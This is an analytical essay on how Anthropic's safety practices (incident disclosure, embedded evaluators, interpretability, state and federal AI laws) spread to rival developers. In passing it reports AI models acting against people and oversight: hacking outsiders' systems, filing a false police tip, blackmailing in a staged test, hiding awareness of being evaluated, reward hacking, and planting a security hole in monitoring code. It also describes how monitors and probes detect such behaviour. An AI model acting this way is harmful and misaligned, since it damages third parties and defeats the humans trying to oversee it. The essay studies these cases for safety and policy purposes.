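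OpenAI also set itself deadlines. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and OpenAI will publish it within six business days if it is ready to disclose, or within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, generally those involving third parties, go on a slower track. This is perhaps the scheme's biggest weakness, because third parties have the most reason to want to know quickly. The oldest of the six incidents dated from the previous October, about eleven months before OpenAI reported it.

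On 9 October, three weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by American government agencies. In one case from July, a Claude model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders. According to Fortune, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic had also written to Congress about incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders' systems, attributing them to a misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later walked the letter back. According to Mowshowitz, the letter was one of the points on Calvin's list that Amodei conceded.

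The order of events suggests that OpenAI's example raised the pressure on Anthropic. But both companies also faced angry victims, independent investigators and an attentive Congress, and either might have disclosed anyway. Anthropic had already disclosed failures of its own in October 2024, when it published a list of ways it had failed to follow the RSP, including a round of evaluations finished three days late. That disclosure was voluntary and prompt, but a late test is much easier to admit than a break-in.

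### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic took the lead again in the autumn of 2026. In September Amodei promised to bring in outside evaluators with access similar to that of employees, and on 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team had six members, with company equipment and workspace. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, a consulting firm. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, warned that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

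A month later, on 16 November, OpenAI announced its own programme with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The announcement set out rules for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and observing cooling-off periods.

This is the fastest that one rival has matched another on any of these practices, and Anthropic's example may well have hurried OpenAI. But in September both companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI had also probably begun before Anthropic's announcement, because four sets of assessors and a dispute procedure are a lot to arrange in a month.

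The new access let METR tell the public more than it could under the tighter terms of its earlier reviews. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the August report, and Anthropic could veto publication, although it did not ask for any redactions. Under the new terms, Anthropic could still redact private information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the missing material mattered.

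METR used this freedom on 5 November in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Under the RSP, a capability threshold is reached if the pace of progress doubles and automation is plausibly a large part of the cause. In its August report, Anthropic described the speed-up as significant but short of a doubling, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

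Anthropic was less confident in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk was low, but also thought it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

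Anthropic's public sentence was probably literally true, but a reader would have taken it to mean that the threshold was still some way off, and Anthropic had recorded its doubts about that for its own staff. Nobody outside the company could have discovered this without access to the private text. This is a good argument for embedded evaluators, and it weakens the case for Risk Reports without them.

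Even with that access, METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative in its companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI is speeding up the company's progress. Anthropic redacted that evidence, explaining that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they have to take the conclusion on trust.

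On 10 November Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for accelerated research, based on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed. Under the RSP, once a Risk Report covers a model that crosses that threshold, Anthropic must give outside reviewers a nearly complete copy whenever the public version leaves out evidence that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk.

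## How interpretability research spread between developers

Amodei's claim that other companies followed Anthropic into interpretability is easier to check than the claim about safety frameworks, because researchers sign their papers, cite each other and change jobs publicly. Much of it is accurate, but the research began at Google and OpenAI, the rivals Anthropic is said to have inspired, and ideas have since spread both to and from Anthropic.

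### What a sparse autoencoder does

A language model's behaviour comes from training, which adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text well, rather than from code that programmers write line by line. Nobody decides what any one of those numbers is for. When the model reads a sentence, each layer of the network produces another list of numbers, called activations. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the activations represent and how they lead to the answer.

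The obvious place to start interpreting a model is the single neuron. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but Amodei recalls in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that the vast majority in language models responded to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model has more concepts to store than neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts.

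A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that tries to undo this mixing. Suppose the activations at one layer are a list of 4,000 numbers, x. The autoencoder turns x into a far longer list, perhaps several million numbers, nearly all of them zero. It then rebuilds x from the few that are not:

$$x \approx b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_n d_n$$

Each d is a fixed pattern of activity across the 4,000 neurons, each f is that pattern's current strength, and b is a constant. Training rewards the autoencoder for rebuilding x accurately while using few patterns at a time. Anthropic's early versions did this with a penalty on large f values. OpenAI's version keeps a set number of the largest f values and sets the rest to zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found this easier to tune (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 2024). Because the autoencoder can use only a few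 patterns for each word, it does best when each pattern matches something that recurs in text. Researchers call these patterns features.

The autoencoder's features come without labels, so researchers read the passages that activate a feature most strongly, name it, and then turn it up or down to see whether the model's behaviour changes as they would expect from the name. When Anthropic turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one version of Claude, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

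The names researchers give to features can mislead. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that both appeared to mean "green" and activated when researchers asked a model the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer to red, but suppressing the other had no effect because it mostly concerned the numerical codes that web pages use for colours.

### Who had the ideas first

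Chris Olah, later a co-founder of Anthropic, began the systematic study of neural networks' inner workings at Google and continued it at OpenAI. In those years he studied models that classified images. His colleagues found neurons for wheels and for cars, and traced the connections that make the car neuron respond to wheels underneath. They called such connected groups of neurons circuits. After Olah and Amodei left OpenAI, Anthropic extended the work to language models, and in 2021 its researchers found simple mechanisms in them for copying text and continuing patterns.

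The autoencoder's origins are even more mixed. It is a form of dictionary learning, which Kantamneni and Engels (2025), then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, trace to academic work from 2018 and 2021. Amodei describes it as an existing technique from signal processing that Anthropic applied "in parallel with others".

| Date | Step | Who took it | Link to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
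| 2014–2020 | Neurons and circuits in image models | Olah and others at Google, then OpenAI | Before Anthropic existed |
| 2022 | Theory of superposition in small models | Anthropic | Its own work |
| May 2023 | GPT-4 writes descriptions of another model's neurons | OpenAI | Anthropic adopted the method |
| September 2023 | Autoencoders on small language models | Independent researchers, including Hoagy Cunningham and Lee Sharkey | Drew on the superposition work |
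| October 2023 | Autoencoder on a one-layer language model | Anthropic | Its own work, in parallel |
| May 2024 | Autoencoder on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model | Anthropic | Its own work |
| June 2024 | Autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4 | OpenAI | Cites and tries to improve on Anthropic's |
| July 2024 | Gemma Scope, a public set of several hundred autoencoders | Google DeepMind | Builds on Anthropic's and others' methods |

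OpenAI's paper came out about two weeks after Anthropic's result on Claude 3 Sonnet. Training an autoencoder on 40 billion words and word fragments from GPT-4 and writing up the results would take longer than that, so the project must have been well under way when Anthropic published. Anthropic's earlier papers did shape it, however. Gao and colleagues set out to fix a weakness in Anthropic's method, in which many features permanently stop activating during training. Amodei says Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Gao and colleagues noted that only about 12 million were still in use.

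Anthropic's influence is clearer at DeepMind. In the spring of 2024, DeepMind's interpretability team named scaling up autoencoders as one of its two main goals. It also published experiments on improving "ghost grads", a technique Anthropic had described only that January for reviving dead features. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had worked under Olah at Anthropic. Most of the safety frameworks lack this kind of evidence of direct influence.

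Anthropic probably had a modest influence on the timing. The independent group published its autoencoder results a few weeks before Anthropic did, so the method would have reached the big developers anyway. Anthropic contributed more by showing that the method worked on a commercial model, which gave other companies a reason to use a lot of computing power on it.

### Second thoughts at DeepMind

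DeepMind was also the first of the three to become less enthusiastic about the method. In early 2025 its team tested whether autoencoders helped with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt absent from the training data. The team compared the autoencoders with linear probes, which are among the simplest detectors. To build a probe, researchers collect activations from harmful and harmless prompts and fit one weighted sum that tells them apart. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that the autoencoders did worse than the probes, which also took little compute, and that the team was giving lower priority to basic autoencoder research.

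Kantamneni and Engels reached much the same result by testing the cases in which autoencoders ought to help most: little data, imbalanced data, wrong labels, or a shift between training and testing. Simple baselines remained competitive. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) later tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were already known. Three of four leading designs accounted for about 71% of the data's variation but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. So an autoencoder can reconstruct data fairly well without having found the concepts the model uses.

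Autoencoders are still useful despite these results, because they can turn up things nobody suspected. Auditors need that, and a probe finds only what someone thought to look for. Anthropic kept using autoencoders and in June 2026 still called them "a valuable tool". In one audit, its researchers compared several features related to desperation and found that turning one of them up made Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail in a staged scenario it would normally refuse to take part in.

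In December 2025 DeepMind's team announced a wider change of direction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith, Nanda, Josh Engels and five others, described a move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" towards problems that bear directly on safety, with progress measured on concrete tasks. Nanda explained the thinking in a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The first influence he mentioned was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that often seemed to notice when it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers had found the internal signals that went with this suspicion and weakened them to check whether the model would behave worse. It did, to some extent.

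This is the best piece of evidence for Amodei's account, since a rival's team leader publicly credited Anthropic by name for a change in his team's work. It also complicates that account, because Nanda was impressed by a small, practical investigation, while Anthropic's official programme was still the ambitious one that DeepMind was abandoning.

### People, money and tools

In his April 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that Google DeepMind and OpenAI had "some interpretability efforts" and strongly encouraged them to allocate more resources to the field. He also warned that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage, and said competitors who disliked that should invest in it too.

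DeepMind showed little visible response, and it had cut back its autoencoder research only weeks before. However, it had already built a great deal and put a lot of computing into research tools that it gave away. By its own estimate, Gemma Scope took about 15% as much computing as training the larger of the two main models it covers.

OpenAI took longer, and it had lost people. By the time the 2024 autoencoder paper appeared, co-author Jan Leike had left for Anthropic and co-author Ilya Sutskever had also gone. Another co-author, Jeffrey Wu, is probably the Jeff Wu on a 2026 Anthropic paper. On Amodei's recruiting theory, such losses should have pushed OpenAI to catch up. It did eventually try to regain ground through an acquisition, but over a year after the essay and under different pressure. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes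 How AI 'Thinks'*, chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders spoke several times with the startup, Goodfire, in the summer of 2026, as staff scrambled to understand how OpenAI's models had caused security breaches.

Anthropic is an investor in Goodfire, which sells tools for inspecting and changing models. Sam Altman's interest in Goodfire's research is hard to attribute to that investment, however. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that the Goodfire researcher who particularly interested him was Nick Cammarata, formerly of OpenAI. Cammarata had worked with Olah at OpenAI on the original circuits research. In October 2026 he argued that individual neurons are mostly understandable, against the view of superposition that had made autoencoders popular.

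Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down. It instead became one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors, analysing models' internals to monitor and debug training runs. Its findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work", which seems right. A company paying for interpretability work because it needs it is better evidence of adoption than a company hosting an inspector.

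Companies seldom publish the size of their interpretability teams, but author lists give a rough idea. Anthropic's main interpretability paper of May 2026 lists 20 people and Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) lists 18, while OpenAI's 2024 paper lists nine and DeepMind's 2025 statement lists eight. The lists include people from other teams, so they show little more than that a start-up can now put about as many researchers on a project as Anthropic can.

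Universities and nonprofits supply much of the rest. Kantamneni and Engels, whose 2025 paper was skeptical of autoencoders, later joined Anthropic and DeepMind respectively, which suggests that both companies wanted critics of the method. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, described in September 2026 how Goodfire used its open models and training data to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples. *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)*, part of a review of safety research in 2025, lists 33 papers on reverse engineering models and 11 on detecting lies, though these counts depend heavily on what the reviewers chose to include.

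Chinese developers contribute at least open models to interpretability research. In October 2026 researchers on an Anthropic fellowship programme improved a tool for reading the concepts in a model's middle layers, and Anthropic released the code with a public demonstration that runs on Qwen, an open model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. A group at Fudan University in Shanghai had already trained its own large set of autoencoders on Meta's Llama in 2024. There is less evidence that Chinese companies use such tools to check their own models before release.

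### From explaining models to monitoring them

Amodei expected that looking inside a model would become a key part of how Anthropic tests and releases its most capable systems. The company has moved some way towards this. Before it released Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, its auditors used a new tool called the natural language autoencoder. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) later described the tool. One copy of the model turns an activation into a written description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for a close match, so the description has to contain the information needed to rebuild the activation.

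Using this tool, the auditors found cases in which Claude believed it was being evaluated but did not mention it. This matters for release decisions because good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model knows it is being tested. But nothing in the training requires the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. Interpretability was one of several sources of evidence in the audit, and there seems to be no public case of a developer holding back a model because of what researchers saw inside it.

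DeepMind's approach was less ambitious. By early 2025, one of its interpretability researchers had worked with the Gemini safety staff on safeguards that monitor the internals of deployed models for violations of ordinary safety rules. Goodfire's probes similarly monitor for reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score by cheating on the task. They detect an internal signal that accompanies the cheating and can flag it in real time.

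On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team said that it too had changed its priorities. Its main aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team had turned towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating activations into text was going well.

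Lindsey's other reasons concern how the models now behave. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI had found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Staff who can no longer rely on a model's written reasoning need another way to examine how it reasons. After the hacking incidents of 2026, Anthropic also had to explain why Claude had acted as it did. DeepMind's team had argued for this kind of investigation a year earlier, using the example of a model that inserts a security hole into monitoring code, because the right response depends on whether the model was scheming or confused.

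Anthropic publicly adopted DeepMind's position a year after DeepMind announced it. Lindsey says the change began at about the time of that announcement, so most of the delay may have been in making it public. Either way, Anthropic did not lead this change. The two teams had met the same disappointments and had similar models to worry about, which would explain most of the convergence.

Anthropic now runs monitors based on these text-producing tools in its live systems, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence. In his essay, Amodei set a goal that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, but it now looks doubtful that this will be met.

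### Why research travels more easily than safeguards

A company can start interpretability research cheaply, because a few researchers can do useful work with public code and an open model. Publishing that work builds the researchers' reputations and attracts applicants to their employer. Anthropic also does not lose sales when DeepMind improves a method Anthropic published. Bioweapon classifiers, by contrast, use computing power on every conversation and turn away some legitimate customers, so a company that copies them pays for them as long as it uses them.

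Interpretability also has commercial uses. Amodei pointed to lending, where the law can require a company to explain its decisions, as a market closed to models that nobody can explain. Goodfire showed with the Allen Institute's models that engineers who can find the training examples behind a fault can fix it without undoing the rest of the training. Some safety researchers worried early on that this usefulness would speed up AI development, and Amodei's commercial argument gives some support to that worry.

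Interpretability is therefore a poor test of whether a careful company can get others to accept a burden. After its breaches, OpenAI had a practical reason to want Goodfire regardless of what Anthropic had done, and Amodei appealed to his competitors' commercial interest when he asked them to invest.

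## Influence on laws and government agreements

A careful developer can also raise standards through the law. When it adopts a safeguard, lawmakers can see that the safeguard is workable and require it of every company, including rivals that have no commercial reason to copy it.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped ARC Evals pitch responsible scaling policies in 2023 and later led the rewriting of Anthropic's, said in February 2026 that he had hoped the policies would serve as a testbed for regulation. Requiring a safeguard would be easier, politically and practically, if several developers already used it. Company practice would become the minimum for regulation if political will was strong, though it might be the best anyone could get if political will was weak.

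Karnofsky thinks the first step worked, because much of the most promising regulation that has passed or come close to passing requires developers to have something like an RSP. But he does not think any law has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards, or a pause under set conditions. In his experience, policymakers care enormously about whether a practice would slow the industry, so they are much more willing to require what developers already do.

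If he is right, this route mostly spreads practices that are easy for companies to adopt, and lawmakers lose an example to cite when a company gives up a demanding promise. Karnofsky considered a version of this objection when Anthropic dropped its implied commitment to pause alone. He granted that regulators might now see company statements as empty talk, but thought they might equally conclude that they can't leave safety to the companies, which he believes is true.

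### SB 1047

The first big test was SB 1047, a California bill that State Senator Scott Wiener took through the legislature in 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write "safety and security protocols", the bill's term for safety frameworks, and submit them to the state attorney general. Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that the attorney general could have held developers liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety, and that developers would have needed a way to switch their models off.

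Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly's appropriations committee in July that it did not support the bill as written. It argued that a law requiring frameworks was feasible, because it had applied the RSP to two major product launches and found it a reasonable burden for any company able to train such a model. This is an example of Karnofsky's route, and Anthropic also cited the OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic frameworks in support. But its leaders had spent months drafting the RSP and still found many ambiguities at the first launch, so it concluded that the state should not prescribe what a framework contains.

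Anthropic wanted the state to act before harm occurred only if a company failed to publish or follow a safety plan, lied about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. It asked legislators to remove the bill's new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and to narrow the whistleblower protections. In exchange, it proposed that a developer share liability for a catastrophe if its poor safety plan had materially contributed, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic called this liability rule the core of its proposal.

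Legislators adopted many of the changes. On 21 August, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and Anthropic's version (Anthropic, 2024). He wrote that its benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though "we are not certain of this".

On the same day, OpenAI (2024) publicly opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier models and that SB 1047 would slow innovation and cause engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) had already attacked the bill, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for a veto. Elon Musk, who owned Anthropic's rival xAI, supported the bill.

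The bill passed the Assembly 49 to 15, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024), and Newsom vetoed it in September. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security.

Anthropic clearly influenced SB 1047, mostly by weakening it. Anthropic defends this by saying that the bill had attracted needless opposition, which its proponents noticed too late. That may be true, but Newsom vetoed the weaker bill anyway. Anthropic had given him a careful list of pros and cons, and a firm endorsement instead might have made the veto more awkward for him.

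### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened academics and industry experts to advise on regulating frontier models. Senator Scott Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed from their work (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). Wiener's office said the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments", meaning those of Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. This statement from the sponsor's office is about the best evidence there is that company practice can become law, but it names all four companies without singling out the one that published first.

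The final law looks a lot like what Anthropic had asked for a year earlier.

| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047 after the August amendments | SB 53 as signed, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers publish a safety plan and choose its content | Plan compulsory, with non-binding state guidance and compulsory audits | Plan compulsory, no audits |
| No new AI regulator | Regulator gone, some powers moved to an existing agency | Incident reports go to the existing emergency services office |
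| Action before harm only for missing plans, dishonesty or imminent catastrophe | Narrower than before, but the attorney general could still seek court orders | Fines of up to $1 million for breaking the disclosure rules |
| 15 days to report a safety incident, instead of 72 hours | Request refused | 15 days |
| Shared liability if a poor plan contributes to a catastrophe | Liability tied to the quality of the plan | No new liability |

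The 15-day deadline is arbitrary enough to suggest copying, particularly as New York chose 72 hours. But 15 days is also a fairly common legal deadline, and the governor's working group came between Anthropic's letter and the bill. The last row is evidence against Anthropic's influence, since Anthropic wanted liability and legislators left it out. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that Wiener ended one message announcing the main amendments with "No liability".

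Other companies wanted less state regulation. OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Trade groups whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta opposed SB 53, according to Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom’s Tech Ties with AI Bill*. Meta itself was milder, calling the bill "a step in that direction" when TechCrunch asked whether it balanced guardrails with innovation.

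In July 2025 an Assembly committee added compulsory third-party audits to the bill over the industry's objections (Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025)), but the final version did not include them. It also cut the fine for catastrophic incidents from $10 million to $1 million and let companies redact trade secrets from their reports, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

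In his October 2026 reply to Calvin, Amodei claimed that Anthropic had argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed, and was not "the limiting factor". The public record partly supports him. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on 8 September, it said developers should have to give more detail about their tests and regulators should be able to update the rules, but it presented these as improvements for later. Legislators had amended the bill three days before, and the endorsement did not mention audits. Anthropic may have pushed harder in private. Given who else was lobbying, Amodei is probably right that his company wasn't what kept the bill from being stronger.

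It is harder to say whether Anthropic helped SB 53 pass. The Assembly approved it by 59 to 7 on 12 September, the Senate agreed by 29 to 8 the next day, and Newsom signed it on 29 September (LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025)). SB 1047 had also cleared the legislature, so the governor's decision was the one that had to change. His stated reason for vetoing SB 1047 can't explain why he signed SB 53, because the main duties in SB 53 also fall only on the largest companies, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with a very large amount of computing power. SB 53 differed in placing a lighter burden on companies and facing less industry opposition. Anthropic's endorsement was part of that shift in the industry, but dropping liability and audits probably mattered more.

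Enforcement is weak too. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* judged that catching a company that broke its own framework would depend almost entirely on a whistleblower. It added that the bill could help indirectly, because courts could use published frameworks to decide what counts as reasonable care. That would restore some of the liability Anthropic had wanted.

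A law that punishes companies for breaking promises also gives them a reason to make fewer. One of Calvin's complaints is that Anthropic was the first company to write a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its RSP, with nothing binding on models it uses only internally. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the exchange, Amodei defended this as necessary flexibility. OpenAI also wrote a second document for the new laws, its Frontier Governance Framework. If OpenAI got the idea from Anthropic, that is a kind of influence the race to the top does not predict, but the two legal departments could easily have had the same idea separately after reading the same statute.

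### Other states and the European Union

New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. That version barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which made it much closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, criticised it as too broad and worried about its effect on smaller companies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating to replace most of it with California's approach, though she kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The final law was acceptable to Anthropic but weaker than the one its sponsors had written.

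In July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed a law requiring third-party safety audits, the provision California had dropped. Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the bill before it passed in May (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*).

On 22 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring companies to monitor models during training and evaluation as well as after release (Goryachev, 2026). On 9 September it endorsed four more California bills, including one for independent risk assessments and another setting standards for AI auditors (Nair, 2026). OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier, so this is a large change, and the kind Amodei's theory predicts. But the reason OpenAI gave was that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July. The break-in cannot explain its endorsement in Illinois that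 spring, so Anthropic's example, or OpenAI's experience of operating under SB 53, may have had some effect before then.

The change also has limits. *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*, in The Information, reports that Anthropic and other big technology firms disagreed over a Massachusetts proposal to make large developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. Anthropic apparently supported it.

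In Europe, by contrast, the law came first. The European Union's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Independent experts drafted a Code of Practice on how to comply, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signatories commit to having a safety framework, reporting on each model, getting outside evaluation in many cases, and promptly reporting serious incidents. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses has to show that it complies with the Act in some other way.

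Mistral and OpenAI both announced before Anthropic did that they would sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also signed, though Google warned that the rules could slow AI development in Europe. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act, and none of the leading Chinese developers signed. It is hard to find evidence that Anthropic affected these decisions. Its Responsible Scaling Policy probably influenced the Code indirectly, since the drafters could consult several working frameworks by 2025, but the Act already required companies to manage systemic risks whatever those frameworks contained.

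### Anthropic's draft federal bill

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have overridden, or pre-empted, state AI laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Days later, Anthropic urged Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal law that dealt with catastrophic risks (Sunil's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026)). Obernolte and Trahan introduced their bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July.

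On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing privately to congressional offices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would examine the companies, which could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. The evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

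In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) explains why safety advocates objected to the bill. Evaluators could certify themselves, so they would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audit. To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not defer to the department or the evaluators. The draft required the court to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving it in use. The bill would also override SB 53, RAISE and the Illinois law, and prevent states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", thought it would probably make a court order against a dangerous model harder to get than under existing law.

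Hashim also says the draft improves on FRONTIER, including in its rules on security and on AI systems that automate AI research. Mowshowitz thought the draft was stronger in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft was a translation of proposals the company had published in June and did not include everything it wanted. He said that Anthropic had held since 2024 that Congress should override state safety laws only with a very strong federal standard. He also said the company would revise the draft to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. He defended the court's role in blocking as a guard against abuse, but agreed that the bar must not be so high that nobody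 uses the power. He pointed out that the thresholds came from California law.

The reply about thresholds is weaker than it looks. SB 53 uses 50 deaths and $1 billion to define the catastrophic risks that a company must plan for and report on. Anthropic's draft used similar figures as the threshold for government intervention. A threshold that is acceptable for planning and reporting can be far too high for an emergency power.

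Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, also rejected the reply on blocking. Some AI accidents cannot be undone, so in his view the government must be able to take a model down first and argue in court afterwards. He noted that it had already done this to Anthropic, on an ad hoc basis, when it used export controls to cut off access to Claude Fable 5. That episode helps to explain the draft, which Hashim saw as a company's attempt to protect itself after a capricious government had targeted it. The fear is reasonable, and a law with clear procedures would be better than improvised export controls. But Anthropic was offering Congress a template for governing every developer, including the ones it considers reckless.

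The draft is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's earlier positions. In his 2024 letter to Newsom, Amodei wrote that a more prescriptive framework could make sense in as little as two to three years. When it endorsed SB 53, the company said regulators should be able to update rules as needed. Its draft, which came two years after the letter and one year after the endorsement, gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

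Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised revisions within days of the leak. In this case, advocates and journalists pushed Anthropic to raise the standard.

### Do safety rules protect incumbents?

Critics say these laws protect established companies from new ones. Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in start-ups, made a version of this argument against SB 1047, warning of "arbitrary obstacles for a competitive industry". The firm's head of government affairs, Collin McCune, later said that SB 53 puts start-ups at a disadvantage.

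The simple charge that these laws shield incumbents fails, because the burden falls mainly on the incumbents. SB 1047 covered only models that cost over $100 million, and legislators raised the revenue threshold in SB 53 from $100 million to $500 million, which leaves out nearly everyone except companies like OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. Most of those companies, or their trade groups, also lobbied against the bills, which they would have had little reason to do if the laws shielded them.

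A better version of the charge starts from Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53, which said the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". Such a law costs the leaders almost nothing, while a challenger that crosses the revenue line has to put all of those practices in place, though the expense is small compared with training a frontier model. Anthropic also gains if its rivals have to pay for precautions it already takes, as it acknowledged when it warned that without SB 53 companies would face growing incentives to cut back their safety programmes in order to compete. The law can benefit Anthropic in these ways and still be good for the public.

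Incumbents can also benefit from a weak federal law that rules out a stronger one, and the leaked draft fits this worry better than any of the state laws. It would have replaced several state regimes with one that only Congress could tighten. It would have protected large developers mainly from governments, and it had little to do with start-ups.

### Elections, Congress and the White House

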